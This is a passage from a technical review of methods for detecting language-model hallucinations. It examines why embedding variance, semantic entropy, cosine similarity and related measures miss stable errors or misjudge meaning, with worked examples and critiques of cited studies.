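2. They asked each question again after a new introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a hard test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
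3. They took the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty by the first token's probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

With the child's introduction, Mistral-7B-Instruct got 1,338 of 17,850 known TriviaQA facts wrong. Depending on the model and measure, 10% to 40% of such errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For example, one of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's known facts was that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but with the child's introduction the model answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of almost 0.

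Some of these errors may be grading mistakes. In one of the paper's six examples, "Molly Parker" is marked wrong as the answer to who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, although she played that role in the 2018 remake. In another, "species richness" is marked wrong as the term for the number of species in an area, although that is what it means. Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors with automatic filters, but these two remained.

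They also tested three ways of screening out the errors. Counting the different answers among the samples missed more errors than using first-token probability or the samples' average log-probability. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' results, although counting different answers is a cruder measure than embedding variance.

A neighbour set could detect some of these errors. Repeated answers to the child's version are all wrong in the same way, but they would disagree with answers to the plain version if the set included it. The two new introductions also often led to different results. When Simhi and colleagues used semantic entropy to identify errors made with high certainty, only 7% to 27% of the questions with such an error under either introduction had one under both. This overlap was greater than chance, so the errors are not just noise.

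The choice of neighbours matters because if a paraphrasing tool rewords only the question and leaves the child's introduction in place, all the paraphrases may produce the same error. Neighbor-Consistency Belief uses related questions to test for a similar fragility, but it requires the correct answers to those questions. The study by Simhi and colleagues also leaves out facts that the model has learned wrongly, and asking the plain question would not reveal a disagreement for those facts.

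### Whether stable errors count as hallucinations

Flouro and Chadwick define stable errors as a separate problem. They use "hallucination" only for answers that change across paraphrases. They call a wrong answer that stays the same "incorrectness" and attribute it to bias or missing knowledge.

The distinction has a mathematical basis. Let *y* be the embedding of the correct answer, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the embeddings of the model's answers, with mean *x̄*. Their average squared distance from the correct answer has two parts:

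(1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*‖² = ‖*x̄* − *y*‖² + (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*‖²

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the embedding variance. If the embeddings for Campbell-Bannerman and Asquith are perpendicular and have length 1, the results are:

| Answers to the Balfour question | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Campbell-Bannerman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half Campbell-Bannerman, half Asquith | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
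| All Asquith | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best and worst cases have the same variance. Only the bias separates them, and calculating it requires the correct answer.

Flouro and Chadwick define hallucination as variance, so low variance rules it out by definition. This narrows their claim but doesn't answer the objection, because a reader still can't tell from low variance whether an answer is true.

The distinction could still be useful if the two faults had different remedies, such as supplying facts for stable errors and reducing sensitivity to wording for unstable ones. But when Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the correct evidence for questions with confident errors, about a third of its answers were still wrong, so missing knowledge can't fully explain those errors. The errors that Simhi and colleagues found are also hard to classify, because they are stable under resampling but disappear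 with the plain prompt. Whether they count as hallucinations depends on whether a question with a child's introduction is a paraphrase of the plain question.

Flouro and Chadwick themselves warn against treating stability as correctness. They asked a small model to name the largest planet, wording the question ten different ways. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and the most common appeared only twice. After compression removed about a third of the model's parameters, six of the ten answers were "the largest planet is the sun". The stability score rose from 0.20 to 0.60 even though the most common answer was wrong.

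This example is not typical of their results on factual questions, where average stability fell from 0.44 to 0.23 after compression. They recommend always reporting stability together with accuracy. That works when testing a model on questions with known answers, but accuracy can't be measured when a detector has to judge a new answer.

### Training a model to give more varied answers

Instead of changing the detector, Li and colleagues changed the model. They wrote several differently worded versions of the correct answer to each training question and discarded sets in which the versions disagreed in meaning. They then fine-tuned the model in two ways:

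- Diverse supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every version of the answer.
- Diverse preference training shows it pairs of lists, and teaches it to prefer a list of varied wordings to a list of near-identical ones.

The aim is for right answers to vary only in wording, which semantic entropy ignores, while wrong answers start to vary in meaning as well. The AUROCs of semantic entropy, averaged over three models and three datasets, were:

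| Training | Average AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.712 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.736 |
| Diverse supervised fine-tuning | 0.749 |
| Diverse preference training | 0.746 |
| Both diverse methods | 0.761 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced about half of the total gain, so the varied wordings can't account for all of it. Diverse supervised fine-tuning still reduced the original model's share of missed errors, with a threshold that left 80% of right answers unflagged. On NQ-Open the share fell from 33.7% to 19.0%, and on SQuAD it went down from 30.3% to 22.4%.

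Accuracy sometimes fell as well. On TriviaQA, diverse supervised fine-tuning lowered LLaMA's accuracy from 69.3% to 60.8%. The new errors might be easy to detect, which would raise the AUROC without making the old errors easier to find. This objection doesn't apply to diverse preference training for LLaMA on TriviaQA, which raised the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816 while accuracy stayed at about 69%. Li and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned model's semantic entropy can predict the original model's errors. A user could therefore keep the original model's answers, but would have to run the fine-tuned model as well to check them.

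Training a model to reword its right answers may not suit embedding measures, because it increases the embedding variance of those answers and could shrink the gap between right and wrong ones. Li and colleagues compared their method with EigenScore but did not report how fine-tuning changed EigenScore.

### Limiting confidence during training

Huang and colleagues tried to prevent confident errors by changing preference training. The standard method rewards the model for widening the gap between its relative preference for a good answer and for a bad one, however wide the gap already is. Their version stops the reward once the gap reaches a limit:

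limit = *M*₀ × exp(−γ*H* / ln *V*)

Here *H* is the entropy of the original model's probabilities for the first token, and *V* is the model's vocabulary size. With *M*₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the limit is 3.8 when the original model puts all its probability on one token and falls to 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability.

After one pass through the training data, Mistral-7B made 2.4% fewer confident errors with the new method than with the standard one (1,591 versus 1,630). After eight passes, it made 35% fewer (1,559 versus 2,409). The starting model made 1,615, so the new method mainly prevented the increase that the standard method caused.

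The limit also made the remaining errors easier to detect. Among confident answers, disagreement between five samples predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.508 after standard training and 0.658 with the limit. The entropy of the final token probabilities still did better, at 0.781.

### Probes trained on hidden states

Trained probes don't depend on spread, so they can in principle detect stable errors. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate confident errors from confident right answers in three versions of Mistral-7B. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.80 to 0.82 at layer 31, near the end of the model. This suggests that hidden states contain information about these errors that repeated answers do not.

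The source of that information is less clear. For instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, 72% of the confident errors came from PopQA, a set with many questions about obscure subjects, compared with 50% of the confident right answers. If the probe's examples had the same mix, a classifier that only recognised which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.61. Part of a probe's performance could therefore come from recognising obscure subjects rather than detecting whether a particular answer is false.

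The probes used 2,000 confident errors, but the paper reports only 1,480 for the model trained with the limit. Some of the examples must therefore have come from another model or another set of answers, so the test doesn't show exactly how well a probe detects a model's own stable errors.

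## When embedding distance misstates meaning or behaviour

Measures of spread miss stable errors because the answers don't differ at all. When answers do differ, the distance between their vectors can still greatly understate or overstate the difference in meaning. Changing one word can reverse an answer's meaning while barely moving its embedding, and rewording the whole answer can move the embedding a long way even if the meaning stays the same. Hidden states can also shift a lot without affecting what the model writes next.

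### Small edits that reverse an answer

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives the example of a clinical instruction, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Replacing "Withhold" with "Administer" reverses the instruction, but the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

The pair comes from an audit of a working system that compares rewritten instructions with the originals and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The system missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, because their cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. Fifteen faithful rewrites had cosines from 0.869 to 0.993, so moving the threshold would have helped little.

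Suppose five of ten sampled answers recommend withholding a drug and five recommend giving it, with identical wording within each group. Of the 45 pairs, the 25 that contradict each other have a cosine of 0.96 and the other 20 have a cosine of 1, so the embedding variance is only 0.02. Ten harmless rewordings with an average pairwise cosine of 0.90 would have a variance of 0.10 and look much less stable.

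Frias attributes the problem to the way people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes one or two words, while restating it faithfully replaces most of its words. In his texts, reversals had a word overlap (Jaccard index) of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. The restatement moved the embedding farther than the reversal in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

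That comparison, however, mixes the effect of meaning with the effect of wording. When Frias matched word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more than the paraphrase did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoders separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, although the audited system's encoder was close to chance. Encoders can therefore detect a reversal, but wording affects the cosine more. This is somewhat encouraging for sample sets, because answers one model gives to one prompt often share much of their wording. Frias used only ten pairs for each condition and one annotator, so the exact figures are uncertain.

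The audited system detected weakened requirements and changed quantities even less well than negations. On a separately written set of edits, the AUROC was 0.442 for negations, 0.125 for weakening "must" to "should", and 0.067 for changed quantities. The last two values are far below 0.5, which means that those harmful edits usually stayed closer to the original than the faithful rewrites did.

The problem is worse in long texts because the decisive word is a smaller part of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR encoder and a 44-word sentence about Fulbright grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, but negating the sentence gave 0.98.

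*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) suggests that embeddings contain information about negation but that cosine similarity makes poor use of it. In models that match images with text, changing "X" to "not X" shifted the text's vector by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions (average cosine 0.62). If both vectors have length 1, a shift of 0.31 still leaves a cosine of 0.95, because cosine depends on the square of the distance. A measure that gave extra weight to the negation direction could detect more of these changes.

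Another option is to retrain the encoder, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does with negated and hedged sentences generated by a language model. Any such repair needs testing on texts by other authors. Frias combined cosine with word overlap. This scored 0.750 on the texts he first checked it on but 0.533 on the separately written set, where guessing gives 0.5.

### Numbers and names

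Embedding distance can also misstate differences between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 encoders on a retrieval task that depended on numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared the similarity of number embeddings with the similarity of the numbers' values and spellings. Spelling was the better predictor for 19 of 24 encoders. 1905 is as close in spelling to 1995 as it is to 1906, since each pair differs in one digit.

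Poor number embeddings matter less when answers are very short. If a model usually replies "42", any other number among the samples raises the variance above 0, even if the encoder places the two numbers close together. This may be why the Radial Dispersion Score did so well on arithmetic word problems despite using encoder embeddings. In a paragraph, differences in wording also add variance, which can obscure the effect of one changed number.

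*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports difficulty distinguishing similar names of different people, such as John Adams and John Hamm, from different mentions of the same person. For the Balfour question, an encoder might place "Herbert Asquith" about as close to "Herbert Gladstone", another Liberal politician, as to "Herbert Henry Asquith".

### Answers compared with their sources

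Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether embeddings can detect false answers in systems that give a model documents to answer from. The basic score is one minus the highest cosine between the answer and any of the documents. Sinha set each threshold to catch about 95% of the false answers and then counted how many right answers the detector also flagged. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers, the results included:

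| Detector | False answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BGE embeddings | 94.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 94.9% | 100% |
| Two classifiers for logical implication | 93.2% | 57% |
| Language model as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The paper often calls the judge GPT-4, but it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The judge flagged 7% of the right answers and embeddings flagged 100%, but these rates aren't directly comparable, because the judge caught only 67% of the false answers. With a threshold that caught the same share, embeddings would still have flagged about 78% of the right answers. This is worse than flagging 67% of all answers at random, so the answers closest to their sources were more often false than right.

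The combined detector's false alarm rate varied widely with the type of error. When Sinha created false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the detector flagged none of the right answers. On RAGTruth, which contains errors that several models made on their own, it flagged 88% of the right answers. On biographies written by GPT-3, it flagged 50% of the accurate ones, but about 92% of the biographies contained errors, so this figure is based on very few texts.

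Sinha's false-alarm rates don't carry over to embedding variance, because Sinha compares answers with sources, while embedding variance compares answers with one another. Two answers that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a document can lie on opposite sides of it and be nearly perpendicular to each other, so their variance would be high. The warning about test data still applies. A detector that easily catches swapped answers may fail on a model's own mistakes, which tend to keep the topic and vocabulary of a right answer.

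### Using direction instead of distance

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, divides false answers into three types:

- Unfaithful answers ignore the supplied document and stay close to the question.
- Confabulations bring in foreign material, such as an invented institution.
- Factual errors keep the vocabulary and sentence structure of a right answer but get a detail wrong.

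To detect confabulations, Marín uses the direction from a question's embedding *q* to an answer's embedding *r*:

δ(*q*, *r*) = (*r* − *q*) / ‖*r* − *q*‖

Averaging this direction over many verified pairs of questions and answers, then scaling the result to length 1, gives a reference direction μ. The score for a new answer is δ · μ, and a low score is a warning. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, learned μ from one dataset and tested it on another, with these AUROCs:

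| Direction learned from | Tested on HaluEval questions | Tested on HaluEval dialogue | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Within a dataset, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.99 on two sets and 0.68 on the third. Across datasets it averaged 0.50, no better than guessing. The reference directions learned from different datasets were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.07. Marín calls the datasets "domains", but two of them come from the same benchmark and differ in format rather than subject.

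The 0.99 on HaluEval also complicates Sinha's conclusion that embeddings can't be used to tell the benchmark's right answers from its false ones. The embeddings did differ, but distance from the source didn't capture the difference. That difference may not reflect truth, however. Marín argues that the detector learned how ChatGPT writes when told to make something up, which would explain why the direction didn't transfer.

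By contrast, a single direction reached an AUROC of 0.96 on 142 human-written confabulations about finance, medicine and law. The May 2026 version describes a larger set of 212 and explains why some confabulations are easier to detect. One false answer describes the gene-editing tool CRISPR as correcting the folding of proteins, which brings in vocabulary from another field and moves the embedding. A false description of the tax rules for a retirement account uses only financial terms, so its embedding stays close to that of the right answer. One person wrote all 212 confabulations, so other people's might behave differently.

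Factual errors are the hardest type to detect with embeddings. On TruthfulQA, the angle between question and answer separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.478, slightly below chance. The January version concludes that embeddings can't detect factual errors, but the May version calls this an unproven working hypothesis. Its example is a question about the capital of Australia, which "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit equally well.

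If a model gives both "Sydney" and "Canberra" in a sample set, the variance is above 0 even if their embeddings are close. The disagreement can be distinguished from harmless rewording only if the gap between the two answers is larger than the spread that such rewording produces.

### Similar explanations with different scores

Similar texts can also lead to very different results when another process uses them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied automatic explanations of features, which are patterns of activity that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a model. One language model writes a short explanation of what activates a feature, and another scores how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity.

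They repeated the process with different random draws of example texts and calculated how much of the variance in scores came from stable differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Perfectly repeatable scores have a reliability of 1. For scores based on predicting the feature's activity token by token, the estimates were −0.02 for one model and −0.05 for the other, which means no reliability, since estimates from samples can fall slightly below 0. The explanations were still similar by cosine, so van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similarity between explanations can't diagnose unstable scores.

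This doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder missed a change in meaning, because new example texts can change both the test and the explanation, and a noisy test gives even identical explanations different scores. When the team only reworded the explanations, the reliability of the same scores was 0.86 and 0.93. The result is therefore better evidence that stable wording doesn't guarantee a stable outcome than that embeddings misjudged the explanations.

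### Right answers that vary

Correct answers can differ in wording, in detail or in the choice among valid options, and these differences raise embedding variance even when no answer is wrong. Balani and Panda (2026) measured this effect on a small scale in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*. They asked a Gemini model each of 12 questions 30 times, mainly to study its reports about its own experience. To reduce differences in style, they had a language model compress each answer to its core claim before embedding it. Their score, which is the same as SEU, was one minus the average cosine similarity between the embedded claims.

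Four of the questions had checkable answers, and the model got them right every time. Ideally they would have scored 0, but the scores were 0.063 for a derivative, 0.064 for a proof, 0.107 for a geometry question and 0.187 for checking a piece of code. Four open questions in philosophy, such as whether people have free will, scored from 0.181 to 0.197. The code question's score falls within that range, although the paper's conclusion states that the groups don't overlap. An alarm threshold of 0.15 would have flagged the code question as unstable even though all 30 of the model's answers to it were right.

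Part of this variation probably comes from the compression step. For the checkable questions, the core claim included the method as well as the conclusion, so two valid ways of checking the code would count as disagreement. Extracting only the conclusion would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help when several conclusions are acceptable.

### Hidden states that move while the answer stays

The same mismatch can occur inside a model. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They shifted, cropped, scaled or rotated each image, or put text over it, and measured how far the model's last-layer hidden states moved. For comparison, they measured the distance between the states for unrelated images.

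In the main test, Qwen3-VL-2B answered multiple-choice questions. For the average hidden state of its freely written answers, the results were:

| Change to the image | Average movement, as a share of the distance between unrelated images |
|---|---|
| Shifting | 4.1% |
| Cropping or padding | 4.6% |
| Scaling | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 8.8% |
| Text overlay | 77.7% |

The text overlay changed the model's choice in only 19.2% of cases. The 77.7% is the average movement over all cases, including these. Even if the state moved as far in these cases as it would for an unrelated image, movement in the remaining cases would still have to average about 72%, so changed choices alone are unlikely to explain the result.

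Two features of the test may exaggerate the drift. The model's choice came from the probabilities of the listed options, while the hidden states came from text that it wrote freely, so the text could change even if the choice didn't. When answers were restricted to the listed options, the average cosine with the original state was still 0.963 after a text overlay. The overlay was also not a harmless change, since it contained statements such as "Answer is X". Random text in the same place changed the choice in 6.4% of cases, and an empty box changed it in 4.3%.

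The arithmetic of the output layer explains how a hidden state can move without consequences. The model multiplies the final hidden state by an output vector for each token, which gives the token's logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the only two tokens are "yes", with the output vector (1, 0), and "no", with (−1, 0):

| Hidden state before | Hidden state after | Cosine | Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after |
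|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 10) | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the state moves a long way in a direction that affects neither logit. In the second, a small move changes which token is most probable. Cosine similarity ranks the two moves in the wrong order because it treats all directions alike.

Hidden drift is a poor sign that the present answer is wrong, but a large shift could still matter later. It may affect tokens further on in the answer or bring the state closer to a point where the model's choice changes.

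### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, measure the effect of a shift on the output instead of the size of the shift. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the final hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen amount ε:

δ_TCB = ε / √(Σᵢ *o*ᵢ² ‖*w*ᵢ − μ‖²), with μ = Σⱼ *o*ⱼ*w*ⱼ

Here *o*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, *w*ᵢ is its output vector, and μ is the average output vector weighted by probability. The derivation has three steps:

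1. For a small shift Δ*h* in the hidden state, the probability of token *i* changes by about *o*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − μ) · Δ*h*.
2. The combined change over all tokens is then at most √(Σᵢ *o*ᵢ² ‖*w*ᵢ − μ‖²) times the length of Δ*h*.
3. Setting this maximum equal to ε and solving for the length of Δ*h* gives the bound.

Like embedding variance, the formula adds up squared distances from a mean. But it measures the spread of possible next tokens rather than of answers, and it needs no samples.

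Liu and colleagues describe the bound as the shift a model can withstand before its leading prediction changes significantly. Strictly, it limits the change in the probabilities, and only approximately, so it isn't the distance to a different token. The "yes" and "no" example shows the difference, with ε set to 1 as in the paper's experiments:

| Probability of "yes" | Token Constraint Bound | Smallest shift that produces a tie |
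|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 3.93 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 35.7 | 2.30 |

At a probability of 0.50, the slightest shift can change the leading token, but the bound is 1.41. Liu and colleagues use the bound only for comparisons, so its absolute size matters less for their purpose.

Comparing the bound across prompts can also mislead, because a high value can accompany either a confident prediction or a very uncertain one. When the probability is spread over many tokens, each *o*ᵢ² is tiny and the bound becomes large. Over 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens the model was choosing among, so less certain predictions tended to score as more stable. Among 360 prompts with confident predictions, that correlation fell to 0.08, and the bound rose with the gap between the top two logits (correlation 0.62).

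A stable prediction can also be wrong. On one arithmetic problem, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with a bound of 8.20. Adding the clarification "7 days" to the question made its answer wrong and raised the bound to 46.97. With a different instruction and no worked examples, the answer was wrong and the bound was about 49,450.

The bound may be more useful for choosing prompts. Liu and colleagues compared prompts selected for both accuracy and a high bound with prompts selected for low perplexity. The two groups had similar average accuracy (0.72 and 0.70), but under small changes to the prompt, worst-case accuracy was 0.65 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

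### Rare jumps and averages

The Token Constraint Bound assumes that the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. For extremely small changes to the input, computers' limited numerical precision breaks this assumption. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, moved a prompt's input vectors along a line in tiny steps and recorded the final hidden state *m* after each one. For a step from ε_{i−1} to εᵢ, their instability score is:

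*I*ᵢ = ‖*m*ᵢ − *m*_{i−1}‖ / (εᵢ − ε_{i−1})

They tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on ordinary questions and harmful requests. The median score was 0 for every combination of model and prompt type, but the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Most steps were so small that rounding removed them and the hidden state didn't change. Occasionally a step crossed a rounding boundary and the state jumped. The jumps were small, and the state never moved more than 0.015 from its starting point, but the scores were enormous because the formula divides each jump by a tiny step.

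Such a mean does not describe a typical step. Suppose 999 of 1,000 steps of size 10⁻¹⁰ change nothing and one moves the state by 10⁻⁴. That step scores 1,000,000, so the mean is 1,000 and the median is 0. Small samples make the mean even less reliable. A random sample of ten steps would miss the jump about 99% of the time and average 0, but a sample that included it would average 100,000. Reporting the median, the share of steps with any change and the largest total movement would describe this pattern much better than a mean alone.

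Averaging hidden states before measuring the distance between them also cancels much of the rounding error. Islam and colleagues added slight noise to the input many times, averaged the resulting hidden states before and after a shift, and then measured the distance between the two averages. In one test, a single measurement gave a sensitivity above 900, although the theoretical maximum was 615. Averaging over 100 noisy runs reduced it to about 600.

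The jumps affect the model's answer mainly when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues created such a tie for the prompt "The capital of France is" and tested a fine grid of tiny shifts around it. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different leading tokens. With much larger shifts (0.1), rounding no longer dominated, and the hidden state moved most in the directions to which the model was truly most sensitive.
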